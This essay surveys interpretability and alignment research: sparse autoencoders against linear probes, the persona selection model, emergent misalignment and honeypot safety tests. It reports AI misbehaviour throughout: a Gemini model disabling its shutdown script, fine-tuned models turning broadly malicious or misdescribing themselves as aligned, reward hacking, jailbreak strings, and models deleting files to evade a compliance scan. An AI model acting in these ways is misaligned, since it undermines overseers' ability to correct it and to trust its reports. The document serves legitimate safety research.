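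In the simpler version, every direction was equally likely to appear. Three designs accounted for about 67% of the variance, which researchers would usually consider a reasonably good reconstruction, but they found almost none of the 3,200 true directions. One of them found 3. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, found 99.9% of the directions.

The more realistic version made some directions much more common than others. All four designs then accounted for about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three found 7% to 9%, almost exclusively the most common ones. This is worrying for safety research, where the concept of interest may rarely be active. But TopK's results show that the failure depends partly on the design, so it isn't grounds for rejecting every SAE.

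Nobody knows the true features of real networks, so for these the researchers used null models, in which they kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random. One version had fixed random directions in the decoder. Another had a fixed random encoder, so that chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move during training but had to stay fairly close to their random starting points. The table gives the paper's main comparison, on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters.

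| Score | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from its features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random SAEs with soft-frozen directions still had considerable room to learn, because each direction only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point and so could turn by up to 37°. The versions with fully fixed parts did worse on some measures, with reconstruction scores of 0.58 and 0.60. The experiment therefore shows that the usual scores barely distinguish a fully trained SAE from one that has learned much less, not that trained SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

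Researchers can also randomise the network and train the SAE normally. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. If SAEs can do this, readable features are weak evidence for the same reason as the sentiment probe on the random BERT.

### What DeepMind stopped and what it kept

DeepMind made its decision before Korznikov and colleagues published these results, and the harmful-request experiment was only part of the reason. In an online exchange about the post, one of its authors gave three reasons: SAEs had failed at several practical tasks, their known flaws kept accumulating, and their few successes seemed narrow or contrived. The author added that finding good uses for SAEs should not have been so hard if they were as good as people had hoped.

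The post and the team's later work set out different decisions for different purposes:

| Purpose | DeepMind's position |
|---|---|
| Finding a network's true set of concepts | Current SAEs are far from this, and there may be no such set |
| Detecting a known property, such as harmful intent | Linear probes are cheaper and better |
| Improving SAEs as a research field | No longer a priority, at least in the short term |
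| Investigating datasets and puzzling behaviour | SAEs stay in the toolkit |
| Supplying SAEs to other researchers | Continued with a new release in December 2025 |

Smith and colleagues also thought that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs. They advised other researchers to spend less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on understanding particular flaws, but did not tell them to stop working on SAEs. They would return to SAEs if they saw an important and tractable research direction, or significant progress on the main problems. In the meantime, they planned to study what changes inside a model during further training, model organisms of deception, and models that reason at length before answering.

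Gemma Scope 2, released in December, covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. The Google DeepMind team said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it hoped others would find the collection useful. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) presents the collection as a response to "a surge of recent work using SAEs" to study the internal workings of models. DeepMind had thus reduced its investment in improving SAEs while demand for them was growing.

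### Whether the test was fair to SAEs

In the exchange attached to the post, Marks objected that the probing experiments tested a wider hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. Marks argued that this could be false of classifiers in general, so a probe restricted to a few features might generalise no better than an ordinary one even if the SAE decomposed the network's activations perfectly. The result would then be a limitation of interpretability as a whole. Marks also saw little reason to have expected interpretability to help with this task.

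The researchers conceded part of this, writing that they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But one of them replied that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs. A slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts. Perhaps harmful intent isn't one of the network's basic concepts, or perhaps the SAE was not good enough to find it.

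The objection doesn't apply to the experiment with reconstructed activations. That probe could use everything in the reconstruction, so a preference for few concepts can't explain why it did worse. The SAE itself must have lost useful information. The poor results of probes that used only a few features are more ambiguous, and Marks's interpretation of them is reasonable.

Marks proposed a fairer test, in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues removed gender-related features from a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies but had also learned to rely on gender. They didn't need labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly asked a language model to rank eight features by their relevance to a task. Keeping only the top-ranked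 feature raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, which gives Marks's proposal modest support.

But the profession task also turned out to have a simple baseline, since deleting gendered words from the biographies worked well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it seemed, but still expected interpretability to help where nobody can collect the data needed to separate two explanations. For example, it may be hard to distinguish a model that reports its own beliefs from one that reports its user's. Another participant doubted that this problem would arise often if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

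The best argument for SAEs is their use in discovery. Google DeepMind credits them with revealing that a model internally distinguishes people and things it knows facts about from those it doesn't, and with helping to extract a hidden goal. A related method, which applies a similar idea to computations across several layers, revealed that a model was planning ahead. A linear probe could not have started such a search, because someone must first decide what the probe should detect. However, Marks reported that a baseline method, searching the training data by meaning, competed well with SAEs in the hidden-objectives exercise.

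### Grounds for retirement

The most straightforward reason to retire a method is that it repeatedly loses to baselines on tasks that resemble its intended use. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on enough datasets to make bad luck an unlikely explanation for the losses, and compared them with methods that an engineer would really have. Together with DeepMind's result, this justifies using a linear probe by default to detect a known property when labelled examples are available. It has little bearing on using SAEs to discover unknown properties. There may also be exceptions for detection tasks. Google DeepMind mentions a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though they lost on English-only data.

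A failed prediction can be stronger evidence than a low score, because it shows that researchers were wrong about why the method should work. DeepMind predicted that SAE probes would generalise better, but they generalised worse. The prediction depended on three assumptions: that harmful intent is a simple combination of basic concepts, that the SAE had learned those concepts, and that using few of them protects a probe from accidental patterns. The failure shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. Researchers have to test them separately before attributing the failure to the method, as DeepMind did when it trained a probe on the reconstructions.

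Researchers can usually protect a method from a failed prediction by changing one of the assumptions. Around 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge such changes. He described a research programme as having a hard core of ideas that its members don't give up, surrounded by a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. A programme is *progressive* if its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is *degenerating* if the adjustments only accommodate failures that have already happened.

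The history of astronomy includes a good and a bad repair of the same kind. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet. From this they worked out where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever confirmed its existence.

For SAEs, the hard core is the idea that activations decompose into sparse, meaningful directions, and the protective belt includes the training data and the design of the SAE. Training on chat data was a fair repair because it implied that SAEs would get better at detecting harmful requests. They did, but this closed only half the gap to the linear probe. Another repair changed the sparsity penalty to remove features that were active too often. It removed them and made reconstruction slightly worse, but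 removing them was all it was designed to do, and the researchers were unsure whether the new SAEs were better overall.

The Matryoshka design, which arranges features in a hierarchy, has achieved more. Smith and colleagues called it a recent reason for optimism because it greatly reduced feature absorption. Google DeepMind used a version of it in the December release and claims on its *Gemma Scope* page that it helps SAEs "detect more useful concepts". But the design was meant to reduce absorption, so a better result on a task that played no part in its design would be stronger evidence. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, the Matryoshka SAE was among the three designs that found only 7% to 9% of the true directions. It found somewhat more of the moderately common ones but missed some of the most common.

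Judged this way, the search for a network's true and complete set of concepts looks degenerating, because each repair has mainly dealt with a known flaw. The use of SAEs for discovery looks more progressive, because it has produced a new prediction of the kind Lakatos wanted. A search that made no reference to refusing to answer found features for known and unknown people and things, and changing those features then affected whether the model declined to answer.

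However, Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme. Such a programme can recover, and he thought scientists could reasonably stay with it if they were honest about its record. Critics replied that nobody would ever have to stop under such a rule. The rule is more useful for deciding how much to invest in a programme than whether anyone should continue it. One team in a field can move on while another keeps trying.

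Cost is a separate reason to retire a method. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* cites about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters in total for the December release. A small benefit might not justify that expense for each new model. Once the SAEs are free to download, though, a researcher can use them to look for a strange feature at very little cost. High costs are therefore a reason to stop making SAEs, or to find cheaper ways of making them, but a much weaker reason to stop using existing ones.

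The last reason to retire a method is that a better one can do the same job. Linear probes replace SAEs for detecting harmful intent, because a company can label examples of harmful requests. SAEs did no better than a steering vector made from one pair of contrasting prompts at suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. Neither alternative is a way to look for concepts that nobody has specified. Asking the model questions or reading its written reasoning can sometimes reveal such concepts, so comparing SAEs with these simpler methods would be more informative than comparing them with linear probes again.

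A researcher doesn't need all five reasons to retire a method for one purpose. If SAEs repeatedly perform worse than a replacement that needs fewer resources, that is enough reason to stop using them as default detectors, whether or not they find true features. Abandoning them altogether would require evidence about every use that still looks promising, and that evidence doesn't exist for discovery. It also helps to say what would reopen the question, as Smith and colleagues did. Anyone who builds a better SAE can rerun their failed test to see whether the gap has closed.

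### A programme built on proxy tasks

Drawing on its experience with SAEs, Google DeepMind made a "strategic pivot" from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team was disappointed by progress towards the original goal and thought that recent models showed enough worrying behaviour for researchers to study safety problems directly.

Under the new approach, a project starts with a *North Star*, a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests. Future models don't exist yet, so the team chooses a *proxy task*, a measurable task on a present model that should indicate progress towards the goal. Before accepting a proxy, researchers should ask whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the North Star, which a lower reconstruction error would not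 do.

A proxy task can measure understanding as well as control. For example, researchers can try to extract a hidden goal from a model organism, or use an explanation of some behaviour to predict which small change to a prompt will stop it. Exploratory projects may begin without a proxy task, but only for a limited time. The team aims for two weeks, though the limit may be longer in areas where experiments take longer. The researchers then look for a task that could confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should usually move on.

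Within a project, researchers try the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning. They develop something more complicated only when these fail. In one case, researchers investigated why a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

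A team that followed these rules would have compared SAEs with linear probes before spending much of a year on reconstruction scores. It might also have missed discoveries that came from exploring SAE features without a task in mind, if those discoveries took more than two weeks to make.

### What the pragmatic programme may miss

One critic who commented on the essay argued that planning for impact steers researchers away from the most important science. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of their theories before developing them. If they had considered only plans that would work within ten years, they might never have started. The critic wanted more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and feared that much of the AI safety field had stopped trying to do such work.

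A defender of the pragmatic approach replied that the great majority of progress comes from small, practical steps. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* instead grants that the objection "might be true", reports disagreement about it within the team, and agrees that part of the field should do curiosity-driven research. But it expects too many people to choose such work anyway, because researchers enjoy it. It also describes the time limit as a point to stop and think, when researchers who still have ideas or see progress can decide to continue.

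Interpretability research has sometimes proved useful in unplanned ways that a proxy task might not have predicted. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points to a 2013 method for attributing an image classifier's decisions to parts of its input, which its inventors used to build a better classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, components that continue repeated sequences, led to improvements in a different type of language model. However, these cases concern the performance of AI systems, so they provide little evidence about how long safety benefits would take. A list of successes also doesn't show how many similar investigations produced nothing useful.

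*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay of December 2025 from a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of full understanding, which DeepMind gave up. It compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger that shows what the program is doing. Someone who knows why a safety technique works is more likely to know when it will stop working. This matters because future systems may differ greatly from present ones, and a result on a proxy task doesn't show whether it will carry over to them.

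The essay also argues that ambitious research does get feedback. Researchers can replace a network's activations with those an explanation predicts and measure how much performance suffers. They can also test whether a circuit works alone. Every existing technique scores zero on the field's strictest measures, so researchers use weaker measures and gradually tighten them. As a sign of progress, the essay notes that the indirect-object circuit of 2022 had more than two dozen attention heads, while new circuits for behaviours of similar complexity have about half a dozen much smaller parts. The new circuits come from models trained specially to be easy to interpret, so nobody yet knows whether the approach will work on ordinary models.

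SAE scores also improved steadily, which is a reason for caution here. Replacing activations with an explanation's predictions is a harder test than asking whether a feature is readable, but researchers would be wise to run it on partly random explanations too.

In reply to the essay, one sceptic argued that no person could hold a full explanation of a large model in mind, because the model reflects too much of the world's detail. Even to answer a single question, researchers would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that might change the answer. If they settle for answers that are only more reliable than those of other methods, the sceptic argued, their work differs little from pragmatic interpretability. The sceptic still wanted the ambitious work to continue as one approach among several. Another commenter thought this work might become more valuable as practical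 signals become less reliable. If developers keep selecting models that score well on a probe, they may end up with models that still have the property the probe was meant to detect, but in a form it misses.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that a proxy in its own programme can drift away from its goal. It gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically. DeepMind advises researchers to attack their own proxies, test them on different data, and replace them when they no longer track the goal.

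It is hard to know when that has happened, because the North Star concerns models that don't exist yet. Independent proxies would help. If a method does well on one proxy and badly on another, either at least one of the proxies is a poor guide to the goal or the method is less general than its users thought. The same check applies to decisions to retire a method. In one experiment, a linear probe made SAEs unnecessary for detecting two unfamiliar jailbreaks on one model, but nobody was adapting the jailbreaks to the probe. If attackers learn to evade linear probes, the comparison with SAEs will need to be repeated with the new attacks.

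## How is a general account of AI assistants tested and revised?

DeepMind could stop using SAEs to detect harmful requests because linear probes worked better. A general account of how AI assistants behave isn't meant for a single task, so researchers can't decide whether to keep it from one comparison. They have to work out what it predicts, find cases where the predictions fail, and judge whether the explanations for those failures improve the account or only protect it from being refuted.

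In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a general account of AI assistants, which they described as useful but possibly incomplete. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. Marks and colleagues argue that it therefore learns to simulate many characters, or *personas*, because predicting a story or an argument on a web forum requires some model of the people in it. They argue that post-training, in which developers turn this text predictor into a chat assistant, selects one of these characters and refines it. They call this character the Assistant and think its traits largely explain how the finished product behaves.

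They credit the idea to earlier writers. One was the pseudonymous janus, whose essay "Simulators" (2022) described language models as simulators of many characters.

The formal statement of *the persona selection model* includes several qualifications. Post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for using a tool. The Assistant can vary between contexts, because training leaves a range of possible Assistants and each conversation narrows it. The language model can also fall out of character or play the character badly. These qualifications are sensible, but they also give a defender several ways to explain a result that seems to contradict the model.

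### What a response implies about a character

Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose the model learns to give the response *y* to the request *x*. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each possible character *c* becomes

P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *c*) · P(*c*).

P(*c*) is the character's weight before training, and P(*y* | *x*, *c*) is the probability that this character would give that response. Training on a response shifts weight toward characters who would readily give it, so it should make the Assistant more like them. For example, when Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and gave 38 as the number of US states.

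The best-known application is to *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to misbehave on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more widely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered this with a dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code. Every answer in the dataset contained a security vulnerability that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. After fine-tuning on these answers, models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not behave this way.

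Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models. They asked each model the original study's eight open-ended questions, 30 times per question, and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
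| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The account explains the last column by the kind of person who would slip vulnerabilities into someone's code without telling them. Such a person is unlikely to be a competent, ethical assistant and may be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. Strengthening those traits would affect every conversation. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a study that found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in Qwen3-32B. Among the paper's own models, those that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60), perhaps partly because they had more alignment to lose. The rule predicts the direction of the change but doesn't explain why some models are unaffected.

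### Asking for the insecure code

If training on insecure code causes broad misalignment because of what the code implies about the Assistant, changing that implication should change the result. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

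In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and left it out when they tested the model. This greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on three datasets, including one of insecure code. An instruction that described the flaws in the code also worked, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention them did not.

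Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. This mechanism doesn't require characters. They also trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English at test time. Speaking Spanish implies very little about a speaker's morals, so inoculation can evidently work without changing what an answer implies about the speaker's morals. Its success with insecure code therefore only modestly supports the persona account.

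A more direct test keeps the training task the same and changes what the model has learned about the behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score in training). They trained a model on documents that removed the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behaviour, and the emergent misalignment disappeared. The persona account predicts this result. It is harder to explain with the rival explanation, though the documents may also have made the cheating less surprising.

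Later experiments narrowed the claim that asking for insecure code removes the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the version of the data in which users request insecure code. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the questions were worded like the training requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o was much less affected, at 0.3%.

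Diluting the bad data with good data also hid the problem. GPT-4o trained on a mixture containing 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when it was instructed to format its answers as a Python string. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in a misaligned model. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained such a model on 10,000 harmless examples, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction, about ten times the rate without it.

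The account permits such results because the context can bring out a different Assistant. Another of their experiments, in which GPT-4.1 learned to give answers that matched Hitler's biography, is harder to reconcile with it. The training data included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and without it the models almost never claimed to be Hitler. But in some training runs, the opposite instruction, never to adopt any unexpected characters, brought the claim back. This should not have happened if the models' character depended only on what the instruction meant, so resemblance to the wording of the training data seems to matter too.

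### Predictions made after the result

Marks and colleagues already knew about emergent misalignment when they published their rule. In the discussion of the post, one critic argued that their account could have explained the opposite result equally well. If the models had stayed friendly, the explanation could have been that most people who write insecure code are careless. A co-author replied that the vulnerabilities in the dataset were too blatant to look like ordinary carelessness.

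Bayes' rule helps to show where the two sides disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careless programmers start with ten times the weight of malicious ones, but a malicious one is twice as likely to write any given answer in the dataset. One example reduces the odds in favour of carelessness from 10:1 to 5:1. After ten independent examples, the odds are about 100:1 in favour of malice. With 6,000 examples, the greater starting weight of careless programmers hardly matters. The conclusion depends on which kind of character is more likely to give these particular answers, and both sides were judging that by reading the examples after they knew the result.

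The calculation is also a problem for the strictest version of the account, which says that fine-tuning is Bayesian updating. Under that version, the malicious character should have taken over almost completely after 6,000 examples, yet fine-tuned models still give many harmless answers. Marks and colleagues themselves consider this version somewhat too strong.

Researchers could make the rule more predictive by using a base model to estimate which characters would write a dataset before training on it. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) examines the related question of how much researchers can learn about a post-trained model's behaviour by interrogating its base model. If post-training only selects and refines existing characters, the base model should already contain all the components of that behaviour.

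*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) partly answers the critic. The researchers extracted a set of persona directions from a model's internals before they had any misaligned version of it, so they could not have fitted the directions to the misaligned models. They then tested the role of those directions in emergent misalignment against matched random controls. They conclude that the misalignment uses something already present.

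The rule also implies that training a model to behave well in one narrow area should make it behave well in others. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) tested this by training models to respond to harassment according to a particular ethical theory, then evaluating them on unrelated harmful topics and general moral statements. In one example, the model trained in consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, agreed that it should maximise the happiness of as many people as possible.

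### Human-like behaviour and shared features

Marks and colleagues also collect examples of behaviour that developers had no obvious reason to train. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Gemini models have expressed extreme distress over difficult coding tasks.

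These habits probably do come from the pre-training text, but a system that copied common phrases without simulating anyone might also write "our ancestors". Another case is better evidence that the model simulates a character. The researchers wrote the start of a private thought for Claude Opus 4 about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock goal for AIs in stories about AI takeover.

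Interpretability offers stronger evidence because researchers can change a model's internal representations and observe how its behaviour changes. In a misaligned version of GPT-4o, researchers found a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. Misaligned behaviour increased when they strengthened this "toxic persona" feature and decreased when they weakened it. Lu and colleagues found a direction in chat models that tracks how strongly the model behaves as the Assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional humans.

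These experiments support the claim that post-training reuses what the model learned in pre-training, but they don't show how much it reuses. Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers will mostly find evidence that supports the account. Some apparent support is also weak because almost any account would predict it. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) claims direct support from the finding that emotion probes work as well on base models as on tuned ones, but a network that predicts stories has to represent emotions whether or not anyone later turns it into an assistant.

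*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers put the values they wanted into a persona during pre-training. At the end of pre-training, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training. The general account of AI assistants predicts this pattern if pre-training supplies the character and post-training brings it out.

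### When the Assistant doesn't behave like anyone

Some behaviour doesn't look like any human or fictional character. Marks and colleagues call this "complicating evidence" and offer an explanation for each case.

Assistants that can do advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare this to a character in a novel who says that water boils at 50°C because the novelist believes it. They attribute the mistakes to the language model's limited abilities, not to how it portrays the Assistant. This explanation leads to a new prediction that other characters played by the same language model should make the same mistakes. It would be wrong if a simulated maths teacher reliably counted the Rs correctly while the Assistant did not.

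When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered "No", and then apologised. Marks and colleagues suggest that the language model has learned two incompatible things about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it says no to simple arithmetic questions. So far, this explanation only protects the account from counterexamples, because a defender can blame any contradiction on two conflicting traits. It would become a prediction if researchers measured the traits separately and said in advance which questions would produce contradictions.

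The hardest case for the account involves strings of near-gibberish that Zou and colleagues found by automated search. Adding one to a harmful request can make a model comply, although no plausible person would become more helpful after reading it. Marks and colleagues reply that the strings exploit bugs in the language model that disrupt its portrayal of the Assistant character. Almost any odd behaviour could be a bug, so this reply also protects the account from refutation. But part of their explanation can be tested. The search looks for strings that make an answer begin with a phrase such as "Sure", and after that opening, a compliant continuation fits the character. Writing the opening for the model, without the gibberish, should therefore have much the same effect, and it often does. Researchers can also test the explanation using persona features. If a string makes the Assistant more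 eager to please, features for that trait should become more active, whereas a mere breakdown need not affect them.

The explanation of the counting mistakes is the most promising protective repair by Lakatos's standard, but its value depends on someone running the test.

### One misaligned character or several

If harmful training strengthens a malicious character, the model should also describe itself as malicious. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. They also asked each model 350 other questions, ten times each, and counted how many questions received at least one harmful answer.

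Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice behaved as expected. They chose the misaligned description of themselves in 96% to 100% of trials and gave harmful answers to 87% to 93% of the questions. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, so a developer who relied on these descriptions would have judged all three aligned. But they gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

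The model trained on bad medical advice does not lie about itself, which counts against the defence that a malicious character naturally would. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description. In their preliminary analysis of the activations, the directions for the two were nearly at right angles, which fits this suggestion. This revision makes the account less useful. The account was attractive because it let a developer predict a character's other traits from one of them, which is harder if the traits can change separately. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the "evil" character as a second privileged persona alongside the Assistant, but these results suggest that there are at least two versions of it.

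Costa and Vicente propose a different revision. On the usual reading of the account, harmful fine-tuning changes which character the model plays but not its ability to play others. They suspected that it also damages this ability. To test this, they had four models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire in the roles of 100 people, ten times per item. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings in 73% of its answers, up from 19%. Across the four models, a measure of how consistently a model answered in the same role fell by 75% on average. The models' scores on a general knowledge test did not detectably fall, so they had not simply become less capable.

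Much of this damage also occurred in the control models. After training on secure code, GPT-4o gave extreme ratings 48% of the time, and consistency across the models fell by 60%. Fine-tuning itself therefore seems to make the characters less distinct, and harmful data worsens the effect. In Qwen3, the activations for 1,000 roles also varied along fewer dimensions after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, although this comparison rests on one training run of each kind. The revision made a prediction that could have proved false, unlike an appeal to unspecified bugs.

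### Is there anything behind the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the account is exhaustive, meaning that someone who fully understood the Assistant would never be surprised by the product. If it is, developers can make the product safe by giving the Assistant character good intentions. If something else in the language model also has goals, good intentions in the Assistant won't be enough. The main views differ over what else might have goals.

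| View | What is behind the Assistant | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth, named after a fictional monster | A language model with its own alien goals, which plays the Assistant to serve them | The same goal appearing under many characters, even where it conflicts with the Assistant's traits |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses characters to achieve some effect, such as keeping users engaged | Changes of character that serve a goal none of the characters has |
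| Actor or author | Another human-like character playing the Assistant, or a story that directs it | Lapses that make sense for that other character or for the plot |
| Operating system | A neutral simulator with no goals | Goals that always belong to a character in the text |

Marks and colleagues report evidence against both extremes. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model would. A language model with strong goals of its own would probably show them outside conversations too.

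A purely neutral simulator's prediction of a coin toss should not depend on what follows from each result. The researchers wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads, and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. They then let the model complete the user's sentence announcing the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this experiment, the base model typically gave each outcome about a 50% chance.

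When the Assistant's preferences also appear in text written in other voices, defenders of the operating-system view can say that the preferences leaked from the Assistant, while defenders of the shoggoth view can say that the language model acquired them itself. Marks and colleagues admit that such observations hardly help to choose between the two views. A preference that appeared across many voices but that the Assistant did not share would be more informative, because leakage from the Assistant could not explain it.

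The router view implies that monitoring for lies could miss some cases in which a model misleads users. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who knows about them and lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the subject came up. The switch would still mislead the user, but a probe trained on characters who lie might detect nothing because no character is lying. Marks and colleagues expect interpretability audits to remain workable because a deceptive Assistant should resemble deceptive humans in the training text, but that resemblance would not help audits detect this kind of switching.

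### Whether heavier post-training weakens the account

In *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post, Anthropic is confident that the account captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete or will stay accurate. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why it might be close to complete today. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities the language model already has, and reusing a character is an easier way to satisfy the training objective than building new goal-directed machinery. However, networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning without human examples, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from a character.

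They expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more post-training, but are unsure whether the second will. They did not find that the account became a worse guide as post-training grew substantially in 2025, though they present this as an impression, not a measurement. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the persona theory explains many observations, including emergent misalignment, but doubts that personas can be relied on to make superintelligent AI safe.

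Measurements so far suggest that how strongly personas affect a model depends on the kind of post-training as well as the amount. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that instructions to adopt a persona had much less effect on models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers than on models trained by imitating examples. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that training the model OLMo-3 on examples strengthened the effects of persona attributes in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

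The reduced sensitivity in *PerMix-RLVR* has two possible explanations. The Assistant's character may have become more firmly fixed, which would be consistent with the account, or the model may have learned to solve these tasks without relying on a character. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by repeating the insecure-code and inoculation experiments on checkpoints of one model from successive stages of reinforcement learning. Under the rule, developers use what a response implies about a character to predict how training on that response will affect the model's other behavior. If these predictions became steadily less accurate at later checkpoints, developers would have a reason to stop using the rule for heavily trained models, though it might still work for lightly trained ones.

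## Why does a safety test that once worked stop working?

A safety test can lose accuracy when developers change how they train their models. Researchers can only validate a test on the models they have. If its scores match how those models behave outside the test, that is evidence that the test works for those models. The scores may no longer track behaviour in the next generation of models, even if the questions and scoring stay the same.

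### When the model recognises the test

Developers look for misbehaviour with *honeypots*, staged situations that give a model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. In one, the model works for a company and learns from emails that a compliance scan is about to expose its misconduct. It could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Anthropic ran 100 such prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 took a misaligned action in about 11% of them, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in none.

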